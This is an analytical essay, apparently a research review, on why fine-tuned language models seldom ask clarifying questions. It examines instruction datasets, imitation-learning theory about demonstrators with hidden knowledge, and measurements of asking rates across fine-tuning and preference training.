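Chat logs contain real user requests that nobody has screened for clarity, so they can include ambiguous ones. But the target responses come from a chatbot, so any habit it has of answering without asking goes into the dataset.

ShareGPT grew out of a service that let users publish their ChatGPT conversations. *ReSURE* (Du, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned models on both ShareGPT, which it puts at about 90,000 conversations, and WildChat, which it puts at about a million conversations from 204,736 users. Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues found a clarification rate of 2% in WildChat and Bing Chat. That rate is directly relevant here because many of the chatbot turns behind it are also potential training targets. False alarms may account for much of the 2%, so the true rate could be close to zero.

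Wang and colleagues split long ShareGPT conversations into blocks of at most 2,048 tokens. A split can put a request in one record and the clarifying question about it in another.

UltraChat contains no real users. ChatGPT wrote both sides of its 1.5 million conversations, which average 3.8 turns. Shaikh and colleagues trained a model on a filtered version and then, for *Grounding Gaps*, searched the assistant's replies for questions of any kind. They found at least one in 11.83% of the conversations. (In UltraFeedback, a dataset for preference training, the figure was 18.35%.)

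The count is per conversation, but a model learns from individual replies. If the conversations with questions are of average length, roughly 3% to 12% of all replies contain a question. The share is about 3% if each of those conversations has only one such reply, and about 12% if every reply in them has one.

The number of clarifying questions among these is unknown. The search also picks up closing offers, rhetorical questions, and questions inside a story or quiz that the user asked for, all of which are common when a chatbot writes advice and essays. It may also miss clarification requests without a question mark, so 11.83% isn't a strict upper limit. But clarifying questions probably make up less than half of the total. Otherwise, ChatGPT would have asked them far more often in simulated conversations than it did with real users, even though simulated users seem less likely to type something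 obscure.

### Filtering for quality

Developers often use a model to score conversations and then train on the best ones, which can remove clarifying questions that other steps left in. Du and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the quality of six conversation datasets, judging each response by whether it met the user's goal in that turn. A clarifying question can't do that, since its benefit comes a turn later. OpenAssistant, whose volunteers were explicitly told to ask clarifying questions, got the lowest quality score of the six (7.57 out of 10, against 9.06 for UltraChat). Volunteers might write worse responses than ChatGPT for many other reasons, and questions may have contributed little to the gap. Still, a developer who used the same criterion to filter individual conversations would tend to discard those in which the assistant asked a clarifying question.

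ReSURE itself is a training method that could have a similar effect without removing any data. During training it tracks the average loss for conversations with a given number of turns. It reduces the weight of any conversation whose loss is more than one standard deviation above that average, on the theory that its targets are unreliable. Du and colleagues report that this improves results on noisy data. But a clarifying question may well be improbable to a model that has learned to answer, and so have a high loss, and the method doesn't distinguish bad targets from good but unusual ones.

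### Newer mixtures

Since 2024, the main open instruction datasets have been mixtures of many sources. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released that year, has about 939,000 prompts. It includes samples from older datasets such as Flan V2, OpenAssistant and WildChat, and much of the rest is model-written problems in mathematics and code. Mathematics problems with checkable answers leave little to clarify, so adding many of them to a mixture lowers the proportion of clarifying questions even if nobody removes any.

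Tülu 3 also includes about 11,000 records from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Some are dangerous, some ask for things a language model can't do, and some leave out information the model needs. For the last kind, a good target points out the gap or asks about it. Even if every CoCoNot target were a clarifying question, they would make up only 1.2% of Tülu 3, and most of CoCoNot is about other things. The roughly 100,000 WildChat records would add another 0.2% if one in fifty of their targets asked for clarification. A rate of around 1% or below therefore seems likely for the whole mixture, though this is an estimate based on its component datasets, not a count.

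Anyone could also search the instruction data used to train Olmo 3. The models that now ask clarifying questions most readily, such as GPT-5 and Grok 4, were trained on data that their developers keep private. The open datasets can therefore help explain only why the open models trained on them seldom ask.

Written guidance, at least, has become more precise. *SIGMA* (2026) uses a specification under which a model should ask before proceeding if a request is "genuinely ambiguous in a way that would materially change the work", but should not ask about the content of tasks that are simple or already specified. The OpenAssistant guidelines did not say when not to ask. A developer who generated targets from the *SIGMA* specification would get clarifying questions in proportion to the ambiguous requests in the data. If every request were clear, the dataset would contain no questions and still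 follow the specification perfectly. OpenAssistant's rules on opening prompts had already pushed its data toward clear requests.

### The questions on Stack Exchange

People have written a great many clarifying questions, and many are easy to find. On Stack Exchange, readers who don't understand a post can ask about it in the comments, which are separate from the answers. For *ClarQ*, Kumar and Black (2020) collected 6,186,934 post-comment pairs from answered posts in 173 subject areas. They then trained a classifier to identify clarifying questions among the comments, and it selected 2,079,300.

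They had no large set of labelled comments to train on, so as a rough start they treated the last comment on a post as a clarifying question if it had a question mark. For counterexamples, they paired each post with a random question from the same subject area. To make the classifier more precise, they retrained it over five rounds on the 40% of positive cases it classified with the highest confidence. They then added the discarded cases back in stages so that it would miss fewer clarifying questions.

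Kumar and Black tested the classifier on 700 pairs that they had labelled by hand. Of the comments it selected, 82% were clarifying questions, and it found 41% of the clarifying questions in the test. A program that accepted every pair would have scored 70% on the first measure, because 70% of the test pairs were clarifying questions, so the 82% is less impressive than it sounds. This hardly affects the estimate of how much such text exists. If the test pairs are typical, about 1.7 million of the selected comments are clarifying questions, and the classifier missed more clarifying questions than it found.

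They also checked whether the questions carried useful information. A program had to pick out the real answer to a post from among 99 answers to other posts. It ranked the real one first 75.1% of the time with only the post, and 79.1% of the time with the clarifying question as well. This small gain suggests that the questions were about details that mattered to the answer.

Each pair would make a training example with the post as the request and the clarifying question in the comment as the target. LIMA also used Stack Exchange, but took the answers. Askell and colleagues took the answers too, and used their popularity as a large source of preference data. Because the site keeps comments and answers apart, anyone who collects only the answers misses nearly all the clarifying questions.

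The comments would not make ideal targets as they are, because people on Stack Exchange often respond to a clarifying question by editing their original post. The archive then holds the improved post, so training on the pair would teach a model to ask for a detail that the user has already given. Makers of instruction datasets could address this through selection and editing, which they already do routinely. People do write clarifying questions, but the datasets lack them because of what their makers chose to collect.

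### What a hand audit could establish

Where a dataset is public, reading a random sample of it would replace much of this inference with a measurement. Suppose someone reads $n$ records and finds no clarifying-question target. If the true rate in the dataset is $p$, the probability of finding none is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 0.05 gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

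$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

One person could read 500 records in a few days. If they found no clarifying questions, the 95% upper limit on the rate would be about 0.6%. If they found five, the best estimate would be 1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 2.3%.

Reading only conversations in which the assistant asks a question is more efficient than reading a random sample of the whole dataset. In UltraChat, a program could select these conversations, which make up 11.83% of the total. If someone read 300 of them and found no clarifying questions, the rate would be below 1% among all conversations with an assistant question, and below about 0.12% in the whole dataset. Random sampling would need about 2,500 conversations to reach the same bound. Selecting by question misses clarification requests that aren't phrased as questions, so it would be sensible to check a small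 random sample of the other 88% for them.

A low rate can still produce many examples in a large dataset. If 0.6% of a million records have a clarifying question as the target response, that is 6,000 records, six times as many as LIMA has in total.

The overall rate also does not show what the demonstrators did when a request was ambiguous, and the imitation hypothesis depends heavily on that. Readers can find out by also marking each request as clear or ambiguous. If 5% are ambiguous, as in the InstructGPT data, 500 random records will contain only about 25 ambiguous requests. Even if none of those 25 received a clarifying question, the demonstrators could still be asking for clarification on as many as 11% of ambiguous requests. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 ambiguous requests, or some 6,000 records.

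## How can training on complete answers teach a model not to ask?

A model trained on answers that almost never include a clarifying question can learn to almost never ask one, even if the people who wrote those answers would have asked whenever they were unsure. Many of them had written the requests themselves, so they were never unsure what was meant. The model learns to answer as confidently as they did, but without the information they had.

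### Frequency

For a request $x$ and a target $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, the usual loss is the cross-entropy, which Wu and colleagues also use for their code models:

$$L = -\sum_t \log P(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x) = -\log P(y \mid x).$$

The sum over tokens equals the negative log of the probability of the whole target. We can therefore sort all possible responses into those that ask and those that answer, and split the loss in two. One part is the loss on the choice between asking and answering, and the other is the loss on the wording given that choice. Let $p$ be the model's total probability of asking on this kind of request, and $s$ the share of its targets that ask. The average loss on the choice is

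$$\ell(p) = -s\log p - (1-s)\log(1-p).$$

Its derivative is $-s/p + (1-s)/(1-p)$, which is zero when $p = s$. So the model with the lowest loss asks clarifying questions exactly as often as they appear in the targets.

This holds separately for each kind of request the model can tell apart. If 5% of requests were ambiguous, and demonstrators asked clarifying questions about all of those and no others, a model that recognised ambiguity would learn to do the same, but a model that couldn't would ask about 5% of requests whether or not they were ambiguous.

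The gradient shows how each record moves the model. Write $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, where the logit $z$ is a score that can take any value and rises with the probability of asking. Let the label $y$ now be 1 if the target asks and 0 if it answers. For an answer, the loss on the choice is $\log(1+e^{z})$, whose derivative is $p$. For a question it is $\log(1+e^{-z})$, whose derivative is $p-1$. Both cases fit one formula:

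$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - y.$$

Training moves the "ask" logit against the gradient by $\eta(y - p)$, where $\eta$ is a small step size. Each answer therefore lowers the logit by $\eta p$, and each question raises it by $\eta(1-p)$.

Suppose a dataset has 100 ambiguous records, 98 with answers as targets and 2 with questions. The table gives the total push on the logit from all 100, in units of $\eta$, at different points in training.

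| Model's probability of asking | Push from 98 answers | Push from 2 questions | Net push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −49 | +1 | −48 |
| 10% | −9.8 | +1.8 | −8 |
| 2% | −1.96 | +1.96 | 0 |
| 1% | −0.98 | +1.98 | +1 |

When the model has nearly stopped asking, each record with a question pushes the logit up much harder than each record with an answer pushes it down, and the total pushes balance when the probability of asking is 2%. If the two records with questions had answers instead, the net push from all 100 would be $-100p$. That is negative at any probability above zero, so the logit would keep falling for as long as training lasted. *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017) shows the same effect in linear models that can classify every training example correctly. The loss has no minimum at any finite setting of the weights, so gradient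 descent keeps enlarging them, ever more slowly.

A real model starts a question the same way it starts an answer, by picking a token from a vocabulary of many thousands, and the same formula applies to each token's logit. When the target begins with "Estás", training raises that token's logit and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to its current probability. The logit for "Who", which could open a clarifying question, falls along with those for the openings of other good translations. The answer target makes a question less likely, but it contains no evidence that a question would have been a worse response.

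A trained model can ask less often than demonstrators do for two practical reasons. First, many products make the model favour its most likely output instead of sampling in proportion to probability. If a model chose between asking and answering that way, it would never ask, whether demonstrators had asked 2% of the time or 40%. Models choose token by token, however, and answers can begin in many ways while questions begin in only a few, so the most likely opening may belong to a question even when answers are more likely overall. Second, the dataset may have few examples of a given kind of request. If demonstrators ask about that kind 2% of the time and the dataset has 50 such requests, there is a 36% chance that it contains no question about any of them, in which case the best-fitting asking rate for that kind of request is zero.

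### Hidden knowledge

A model can learn to ask few questions because its training data contains few, but that doesn't necessarily mean the demonstrators were careless. Suppose 70% of the people who type "Write 03/04/2025 in words" put the month first and mean 4 March, while the other 30% mean 3 April. If each demonstrator writes both the request and the target, as most of Dolly's contributors did, they already know which date they mean, so every target is correct and none contains a question.

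The model sees only the digits. The lowest loss it can reach comes from giving 70% probability to "4 March", 30% to "3 April" and nothing to asking. If it samples its response in those proportions, it matches the user when both mean March or both mean April:

$$0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58.$$

If it always gives the likelier reading, it matches 70% of users. So a model trained entirely on correct answers is wrong for 30% or 42% of the people who send this request, and it writes the wrong date as confidently as the right one. A model that asked could get the date right for everyone, at the price of an extra turn. (Whether that price is worth paying depends on the request.)

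Training on a million records of the same sort wouldn't teach the model to ask. It would only make the model's estimate of the 70/30 split more precise. The loss also heavily penalizes asking. On these records, the unavoidable uncertainty about the date produces an average loss of 0.61, using natural logarithms. A model that asked half the time and otherwise kept the right proportions would incur a further $\log 2$, or 0.69, on every record. One that always asked would have an infinite loss. The loss depends only on the probability of the recorded target, so the better answer that a question would lead to doesn't reduce it.

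Demonstrators who answer strangers' requests can have the same effect by guessing what the requests mean. If they all read 3/4 with the month first, every target will give the date as 4 March, and nothing in the data will show that they guessed.

*behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a language model trained to reproduce human demonstrations (behaviour cloning) will ask too few questions about common sense if the demonstrator has more of it than the model does. The model copies how often the person asks, then in effect guesses what it doesn't know and acts as though it had observed it. The post adds that a developer who forgets to supply some information gets no warning from the model.

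Conversely, a model that knows more than its demonstrators would copy their questions and ask for things it didn't need. The missing knowledge also doesn't have to be about the user. In the post's example, a person who is good at mental arithmetic seldom uses a calculator, and a model that imitates that person learns to use one just as seldom, even though it is bad at arithmetic.

### Imitating a better-informed demonstrator

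Researchers in robotics and reinforcement learning worked out much of this before anyone applied it to chatbots. They often train a policy to copy an expert that can see more than the policy will, such as a path planner with the complete map. The theory is relevant because fine-tuning on target responses is imitation in the same formal sense. Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, describe imitation learning as now the main framework for understanding how language models are trained. But most of the results concern long sequences of actions, and a single-turn record has only one response.

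The result that carries over most cleanly comes from Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*. Let $S$ be the full situation, including whatever only the demonstrator knows, and let $o = f(S)$ be the part that the imitator sees. If $\pi^{\text{demo}}(S)$ gives the demonstrator's probabilities for each action, the imitator with the lowest expected cross-entropy follows

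$$\pi^{\text{IL}}(o) = \mathbb{E}\left[\pi^{\text{demo}}(S) \mid f(S) = o\right].$$

The imitator averages the demonstrator's behaviour over everything it can't see. In the date example, it averages a policy that always writes March with one that always writes April, weighted 70 to 30. If no demonstrator asks in any of the situations that look alike to the imitator, the average probability of asking is zero, so the imitator never asks either.

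The proof first groups together the situations that look the same to the imitator, which turns the expected loss into a comparison between the imitator's policy and the demonstrators' average. By Gibbs' inequality, cross-entropy is lowest when the two distributions are equal. The proof assumes that the imitator can represent any policy based on what it sees, and that training finds the exact minimum. Both assumptions hold only approximately for a real network. The proof makes no assumption about the number of steps, so it covers single-turn text if we treat the whole response as one action.

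Weihs and colleagues illustrate the damage with a game of four doors. One door has a reward of 1 behind it, but opening it takes a long code that the player must find by trial and error. The other three open freely. One of them, which changes from game to game, has a reward of 2, and the other two have a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows which door has the reward of 2 and always opens it. An imitator who doesn't know opens one of the three at random and loses two thirds of a point on average, when it could have earned 1 by finding the code.

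Informed demonstrators don't need to ask, just as they don't need the safe door. Weihs and colleagues argue that an imitator would have to find the door's long code by luck before later reward-based training could help it. But a clarifying question is one ordinary sentence, which the model can probably write already.

The tiger problem is a closer parallel to asking. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (Arora, Choudhury and Scherer, 2018) uses it to show why some planning methods never gather information. A tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the other door scores 100 points, opening the tiger's door scores nothing, and listening loses 1 point but reveals where the tiger is. Someone who already knows where it is never listens, so a planner or imitator built from that person's behaviour doesn't listen either. It opens a door at random and scores 50 on average, whereas listening first would have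 scored 99.

Arora and colleagues prove that whenever the benefit of the information exceeds the penalty for obtaining it, such methods fall short by at least the difference, which is 49 here. Their proof requires that the informed expert never takes the informative action and that this action only produces an observation. A clarifying question about the date fits both conditions reasonably well, apart from the irritation it may cause. The shortfall therefore exists for a single request, but the benefit of asking comes only in a second turn.

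### Guessing, then believing the guess

Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box. A model of the expert's behaviour that lacks this information gives each box a probability of one half. Sampling from those probabilities is mathematically the same as first guessing where the prize is and then doing what the expert would do if the guess were true. *Adaptive Information Gathering via Imitation Learning* (2017) proves an equivalent result for policies that imitate an oracle with the full map of the world. The result doesn't depend on a long sequence, so it applies exactly to a single-turn response. Sampling "3 April" is in effect picking a user at random and answering that user.

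The trouble grows after the guess. In the training data, the expert's choice of a box is perfect evidence of where the prize is. If the model treats its own choice as the same kind of evidence, it becomes certain of finding a prize that is really there half the time. Ortega and colleagues call this self-delusion. The correction is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, written $\mathrm{do}(a)$, from which it can learn nothing about facts that were settled beforehand:

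$$P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid a = 1) = 1, \qquad P(\text{prize in box 1} \mid \mathrm{do}(a = 1)) = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

Suppose the model has written "4 March 2025" and the user then asks which day of the week that was. In the training data, a demonstrator who wrote "4 March" knew the user meant March, so "Tuesday" always followed. The model will say Tuesday. But 30% of the users who got this answer meant 3 April, a Thursday, and the second turn was the last good chance to find out. The same thing can happen within one long response, when the model chooses a reading in the first line and bases the rest on it.

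Ortega and colleagues also ran a small simulation of a slot machine with five arms, one of which paid out most often. The model imitated an expert who mostly pulled the best arm. When the model treated its own past pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of three runs. When it treated them as interventions, it found the best arm in all three. Six runs of twenty pulls can illustrate the problem but are too few to measure it. In one of the two failed runs, the model got a payout from arm 3 on the first pull and was still pulling that arm at the end, though only four of the 19 later pulls had paid out.

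All of this assumes that the request doesn't reveal a fact needed to answer it. If the person who wants the date in words also mentions a dentist in Ohio, the model can infer the month. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible when the observations are this informative. The effect is worst when the request is ambiguous and the model can't gather more information.

They also explain why recorded demonstrations alone can't fix the problem. To learn what to do after its own wrong guess, the model needs to see what the expert would have done at that point, but the dataset only has what the expert did after a correct choice. Collecting every possible conversation wouldn't help, because each one would still depend on what its demonstrator privately knew.

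Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study when an imitator can recover from not knowing a fact that stays fixed throughout an episode, given that it gets clues to the fact along the way. They compare off-policy training, which uses only recorded demonstrations, as ordinary supervised fine-tuning does, with on-policy training, in which the imitator acts and either an expert corrects it or it keeps interacting with the environment.

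They prove that the on-policy imitator's average performance approaches the expert's as the episode gets longer, while the off-policy imitator may never recover from its early mistakes. In their version of the slot machine, some off-policy imitators picked an arm at random, which was the right one only one time in five, and were still pulling it after 2,000 steps. In a simulated running task, giving the off-policy imitator a memory of its recent actions made it perform worse on average, apparently because it learned to repeat those actions.

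The guarantee for on-policy training requires episodes of unlimited length, clues that eventually reveal the hidden fact, and mistakes that the imitator can recover from. A single-turn exchange has none of these, so the guarantee doesn't apply. The theory also says that every imitator guesses at the first step because it has no clues yet, and this does apply, since a single-turn exchange has only that step. In longer conversations, the clues come from users who object to an answer, and the theory suggests that a model trained only on recorded conversations may use those clues badly.

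*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) studies more generally when imitation can succeed if the demonstrator and the imitator see different things. For example, a driver hears car horns, but a system trained only on images to imitate the driver does not. Earlier work had solved the case of a single decision, the case closest to single-turn text. According to Swamy and colleagues' summary of this literature, imitation can fail when a hidden feature affects the demonstrator's behaviour but is missing from what the imitator sees. In the date example, the hidden feature is whether the writer puts the month first.

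### Traces of the demonstrator's knowledge in text

Hidden knowledge measurably affects language models, though the clearest experiment is about mathematics. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) had a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model solve 100 problems with and without a full worked solution in its prompt. They counted ten words that tend to go with doubt, such as "wait", "maybe" and "check". The model used an average of 182.5 of these words per response without the solution and 8.8 with it. Its responses were also much shorter with the solution, but that explains only part of the drop, since the words fell from about 14 per thousand tokens to about 5.

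They then fine-tuned the same model on 800 correct responses of one kind or the other. On AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, the original model scored 54.8%. It scored 51.0% after training on responses written without the solution, and 20.2% after training on those written with it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the responses written with the solution taught the model a style of reasoning that assumes information it won't have.

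This is good evidence that correct targets can teach the wrong habit when their author knew too much. It is weaker evidence about clarifying questions, because a model that writes "wait" is checking its own reasoning rather than looking for something a user could supply. The two sets of targets also differed in length, at about 12,000 tokens against 2,000, so some of the damage may come from learning to stop early. Not all extra knowledge had this effect, since the model still used 159.8 words of doubt per response when Kim and colleagues cut the worked solution down to its short final write-up.

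In *Learning from a Thoughtful Teacher* (2026), models trained to match a teacher that could see the solution sometimes referred to "the given solution" when they had been given only the question.

Some remedies follow from the theory. Weihs and colleagues propose copying the demonstrator only where the imitator could reproduce the demonstrator's choice from the information it has, and learning from reward elsewhere. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model learns from a better-informed copy of itself, describes a related technique, DemoPSD. It ignores the informed copy at tokens where the copy's predictions differ too much from the model's. Applied to the date, this would stop training the model to guess between March and April, but the model would still need new targets or reward to learn to ask.

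### What the mechanisms leave open

Fine-tuning may stop well short of the minimum of the loss. Suppose a model starts out asking clarifying questions in response to about half the requests of some kind, then trains with a step size of 0.1 on records that all have answers. The gradient formula gives about 1,000 records to bring the asking rate down to 1%, and about 10,000 to reach 0.1%. Each further tenfold drop takes roughly ten times as many records, because each new answer changes the model less as its asking rate falls. A model that learned to ask in pretraining can therefore keep some tendency to do so. Even if that tendency is too weak to show, the model may still be able to word a question, and a prompt may get it to ask one.

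The derivation also concerns requests of the same kind as those in the data. If an instruction dataset contains almost no ambiguous requests, what matters is how training on clear requests changes behaviour on ambiguous ones. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula from Ren and Sutherland for how one training example changes the prediction on another. Reduced to the choice between asking and answering, it reads

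$$\Delta z(x') \approx -\eta\, k(x', x)\,\bigl(p(x) - y\bigr).$$

The last factor is the gradient from before, for a training record with request $x$. The new factor, $k(x', x)$, measures how much the two requests depend on the same weights. If it is positive, training on an answer to $x$ makes the model less likely to ask about $x'$, and if it is zero, that likelihood doesn't change. The formula holds for one small training step. Because $k$ depends on the network and changes during training, it can't be determined from the wording of the two requests.

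A toy model shows how training only on clear requests can also make a model ask less about ambiguous ones. Suppose a model starts out asking about 5% of clear requests and 50% of ambiguous ones, and its logit for asking is the sum of a general tendency to ask, which applies to every request, and a bonus for ambiguous requests. It is then trained only on clear requests with complete answers, until it asks about 0.1% of them. This lowers the general tendency and leaves the bonus unchanged, so the asking rate on ambiguous requests drops from 50% to 1.9%, even though the model has never trained on one and can still tell the two kinds apart. If it had used entirely separate weights for ambiguous requests, the rate would have stayed at 50%.

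Actual models could fall anywhere between these cases, and experiments in training them to ask give mixed evidence about where. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that fine-tuning quickly taught models when to ask, even though they had previously answered nearly every ambiguous question. We would expect this if the models could still recognize ambiguity and only their general tendency to ask was low. But *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on synthetic conversations did not generalize reliably to new situations, and that the fine-tuned models did slightly worse than the original models.

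## At which stage of training does asking become rarer?

Models' asking rate should drop during supervised fine-tuning if they learn from complete answers not to ask, or later, during preference training, if that is what discourages questions. The few existing measurements tend to show the drop during fine-tuning, but the differences are small, and a base model is hard to test fairly because it may just continue the user's text. Preference training has a clearer effect on where in a conversation models ask than on how often they ask.

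### Models in the expert's place

*Grounding Gaps* (Shaikh and colleagues, 2023, revised 2024) reports the first direct test. It used three collections of written conversations between people, each with one speaker in an expert's role: crowdworkers with some training in emotional support, teachers giving English lessons in a chatroom, and crowdworkers persuading others to donate to charity. The researchers took 100 conversations from each collection and cut them to a fixed length (22 messages for emotional support).

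At each of the expert's turns, the researchers gave a model the conversation so far, with a brief instruction such as to role-play a therapist, and had it write the next message. They went back to the human conversation for each new turn, so an odd reply from the model couldn't affect later ones. The model and the human expert were therefore responding to the same conversation at the same points, unlike the speakers in the chat logs.

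When GPT-3.5 took the expert's role, it almost never asked for clarification. In the emotional-support conversations, people asked for clarification in 3.05% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in none. The teachers did so in 3.77% of theirs and GPT-3.5 in 0.57%. GPT-3.5 never asked for clarification in the persuasion conversations either, but people did so in only 0.28% of messages, so the difference was small. The overall gap of 77.5% is an average over very different cases. GPT-3.5 asked follow-up questions nearly as often as the teachers did (11.6% of messages against 12.0%).

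A model could clarify as often as people do but at the wrong moments. To check for this, Shaikh and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of messages on which the model and the human both clarify or neither does. $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance, given how often each clarifies. GPT-3.5's kappa for clarification was close to zero in all three collections.

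Two people don't agree perfectly either. Shaikh and colleagues paid therapists and counsellors to write the next message at 50 points in the emotional-support conversations. Two people worked separately on each point, and their kappa for clarification was 0.48. That figure is based on only four clarifications, so it is a very rough guide to what a good model could reach.

### Twenty checkpoints of one model

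OpenAI doesn't release intermediate versions of its models, so Shaikh and colleagues trained an open one, Mistral 7B. They fine-tuned it for three passes over a filtered version of UltraChat and saved ten evenly spaced checkpoints. They picked the checkpoint that agreed most closely with the human supporters and trained it by DPO for three passes over UltraFeedback, again saving ten. Each checkpoint wrote the supporter's messages in the emotional-support conversations.

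During fine-tuning, agreement on clarification did not correlate with the number of training steps. During DPO, it tended to fall as training went on, with a correlation of −0.78. Shaikh and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning does not improve grounding and that preference training erodes it.

This conclusion is about agreement, which can fall while the asking rate stays the same. If people clarify in 30 of 1,000 messages and a model also clarifies in 30, five of which are the same messages, kappa is 0.14. If the model still clarifies in 30 messages but only two are the same, kappa drops to 0.04.

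The asking rates show a different pattern. The table lists them in the emotional-support conversations for Mistral and for a set of Llama models that Shaikh and colleagues also tested.

| Who writes the supporter's messages | Messages that clarify | Agreement with people on clarification (kappa) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.05% | 0.48 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.47% | 0.12 |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 0.93% | 0.10 |
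| Llama 7B, base model | 3.01% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned | 2.24% | 0.14 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned, then DPO | 2.11% | 0.05 |
| Llama 7B, fine-tuned, then PPO | 2.58% | 0.07 |

Mistral clarified about twice as often after DPO as before it, but the 95% intervals (±0.5 points before and ±0.8 after) overlap heavily. The rates for Mistral and the OpenAI models are all close to multiples of 0.116%, which suggests about 860 messages per model. That would mean Mistral clarified four times after fine-tuning and eight times after DPO, while people did so about 26 times. Four extra messages are too few to show that DPO made Mistral ask more, but there is no sign that it asked less.

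Even the decline in agreement calls for some caution. DPO began from the best of ten checkpoints, and that checkpoint's lead was probably partly luck, so its agreement would tend to fall with further training anyway. Successive checkpoints of a single run also resemble each other, so ten of them provide less evidence than ten independent measurements. When a checkpoint clarifies only a handful of times, one or two messages can change its kappa a lot. The decline is still probably real, because agreement on follow-ups and acknowledgements also fell (correlations of −0.70 and −0.89), and the Llama models show the same pattern.

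A more serious weakness of the flat result for fine-tuning is that Shaikh and colleagues didn't measure Mistral beforehand. They took ten checkpoints over three passes through the data, so the first came almost a third of the way through the first pass. If the filter kept only a tenth of UltraChat's 1.5 million conversations, Mistral had already trained on 45,000 by then, in about 350 steps. The small base model in the RLHF Book's exercise took roughly that long to settle into concise answers. Mistral could have lost most of its tendency to ask before the first measurement, in which case the later checkpoints would have shown no further trend.

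### A base model that clarified as often as people

The Llama results fill part of this gap. Shaikh and colleagues tested versions of Llama 7B from Archangel, a suite of models that other researchers released in 2024 to compare methods of preference training. These versions were trained on a mixture of human data that included OpenAssistant. One had gone through DPO, and another through PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm. Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B with no instruction training.

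The base model clarified in 3.01% of messages, almost exactly as often as the human supporters. This fits the frequency argument, since a model trained on human-written text should copy how often people ask. Matching that rate doesn't show that the model knows when to ask, and its agreement with people (kappa 0.14) is far below the agreement between two people (0.48).

Llama asked for clarification about a quarter less often after fine-tuning. DPO hardly changed the rate further, and after PPO it was higher than after fine-tuning alone. The largest drop therefore came at fine-tuning, although Shaikh and colleagues describe preference training as the stage that erodes grounding. They report that PPO made grounding acts 7% rarer on average, but within that average follow-ups fell 20% and acknowledgements 16%, while clarifications rose 15%.

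The drop at fine-tuning is only about seven messages, however. If the Llama models also wrote about 860 messages each, the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of 2.3 points to a rise of 0.7, so fine-tuning may have removed most of the clarifications or none. By contrast, fine-tuning left agreement unchanged, while DPO and PPO each cut it by more than half.

The gap between the two fine-tuned models, 2.24% for Llama and 0.47% for Mistral, is probably not due to chance. If models imitate their training data, we would expect a gap in this direction. Llama's data included conversations by OpenAssistant's volunteers, whose guidelines told them to ask about unclear requests. Mistral's came from ChatGPT, which never asked a clarifying question when it played the supporter in these same conversations. But Llama and Mistral also had different pretraining, and without a measurement of the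 base Mistral we can't tell how much of the gap existed before fine-tuning.

This test suits base models better than most tests do, because continuing a dialogue between two people is close to what pretraining teaches. It also differs from ordinary use of an assistant. A supporter who asks whether someone's partner cheated before the breakup is checking their understanding, and has no task to complete instead of asking. A model could keep asking questions like this and still guess what a user means, rather than ask, when the user requests a translation.

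### Replies to forum posts

*How Do LLMs Ask Questions?* (Jung, Mun and colleagues, 2025) compared base and tuned models on material closer to ordinary requests. The researchers collected 3,564 posts from r/NoStupidQuestions, a Reddit forum for questions on any topic. Half of the posts had drawn several questions from human commenters and half had drawn none. The researchers had models reply to the posts, then used OpenAI's o3 to sort the questions in the replies by purpose. Its labels agreed well with human labels (kappa = 0.78).

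Clarifying questions fall mainly into two of Jung and colleagues' categories, requests for information and requests for confirmation. The base versions of OLMo 2 13B and Qwen3 30B asked more questions of both kinds than their tuned versions did, whereas Llama 4 Maverick asked more of both after tuning. For OLMo 2, Jung and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model separately from the final one, and the base model asked more than either, so the drop in that model had already happened by the end of supervised fine-tuning.

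Llama 4's extra questions were probably not clarifying ones. Jung and colleagues found that models often end a long reply by offering to say more or asking what the user thinks. The tuned Llama 4 Maverick also scored very low on asking clarifying questions in *HumanAgencyBench*, so it seems to have learned to keep conversations going but not to ask what the user means.

Their score for information requests can also change when the number of requests doesn't, because each question in a reply with $n$ questions counts as $1/n$. If a reply's only question asks for the user's age, that request adds 1 to the score. If the reply also contains three rhetorical questions, the same request adds only 1/4. A tuned model could therefore score lower just because it uses more rhetorical questions. This could explain some of the drop in Qwen3, which used more of them after tuning, but it can't easily explain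 the result for OLMo 2, whose use of rhetorical questions did not differ significantly between stages.

The bigger difficulty is that a base model treats a post as a document to continue. Their simplest prompt contains only the post's title and body. A tuned model takes this as a user's message and replies, but a base model writes what might come next on the page, which on Reddit is often a comment. Commenters do ask posters questions, so a base model that writes "How old are you?" may be producing a plausible comment by a stranger. It may also continue with more posts. In *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE*, Patel (2025) says base models tend to add further questions because their training text contains lists of questions.

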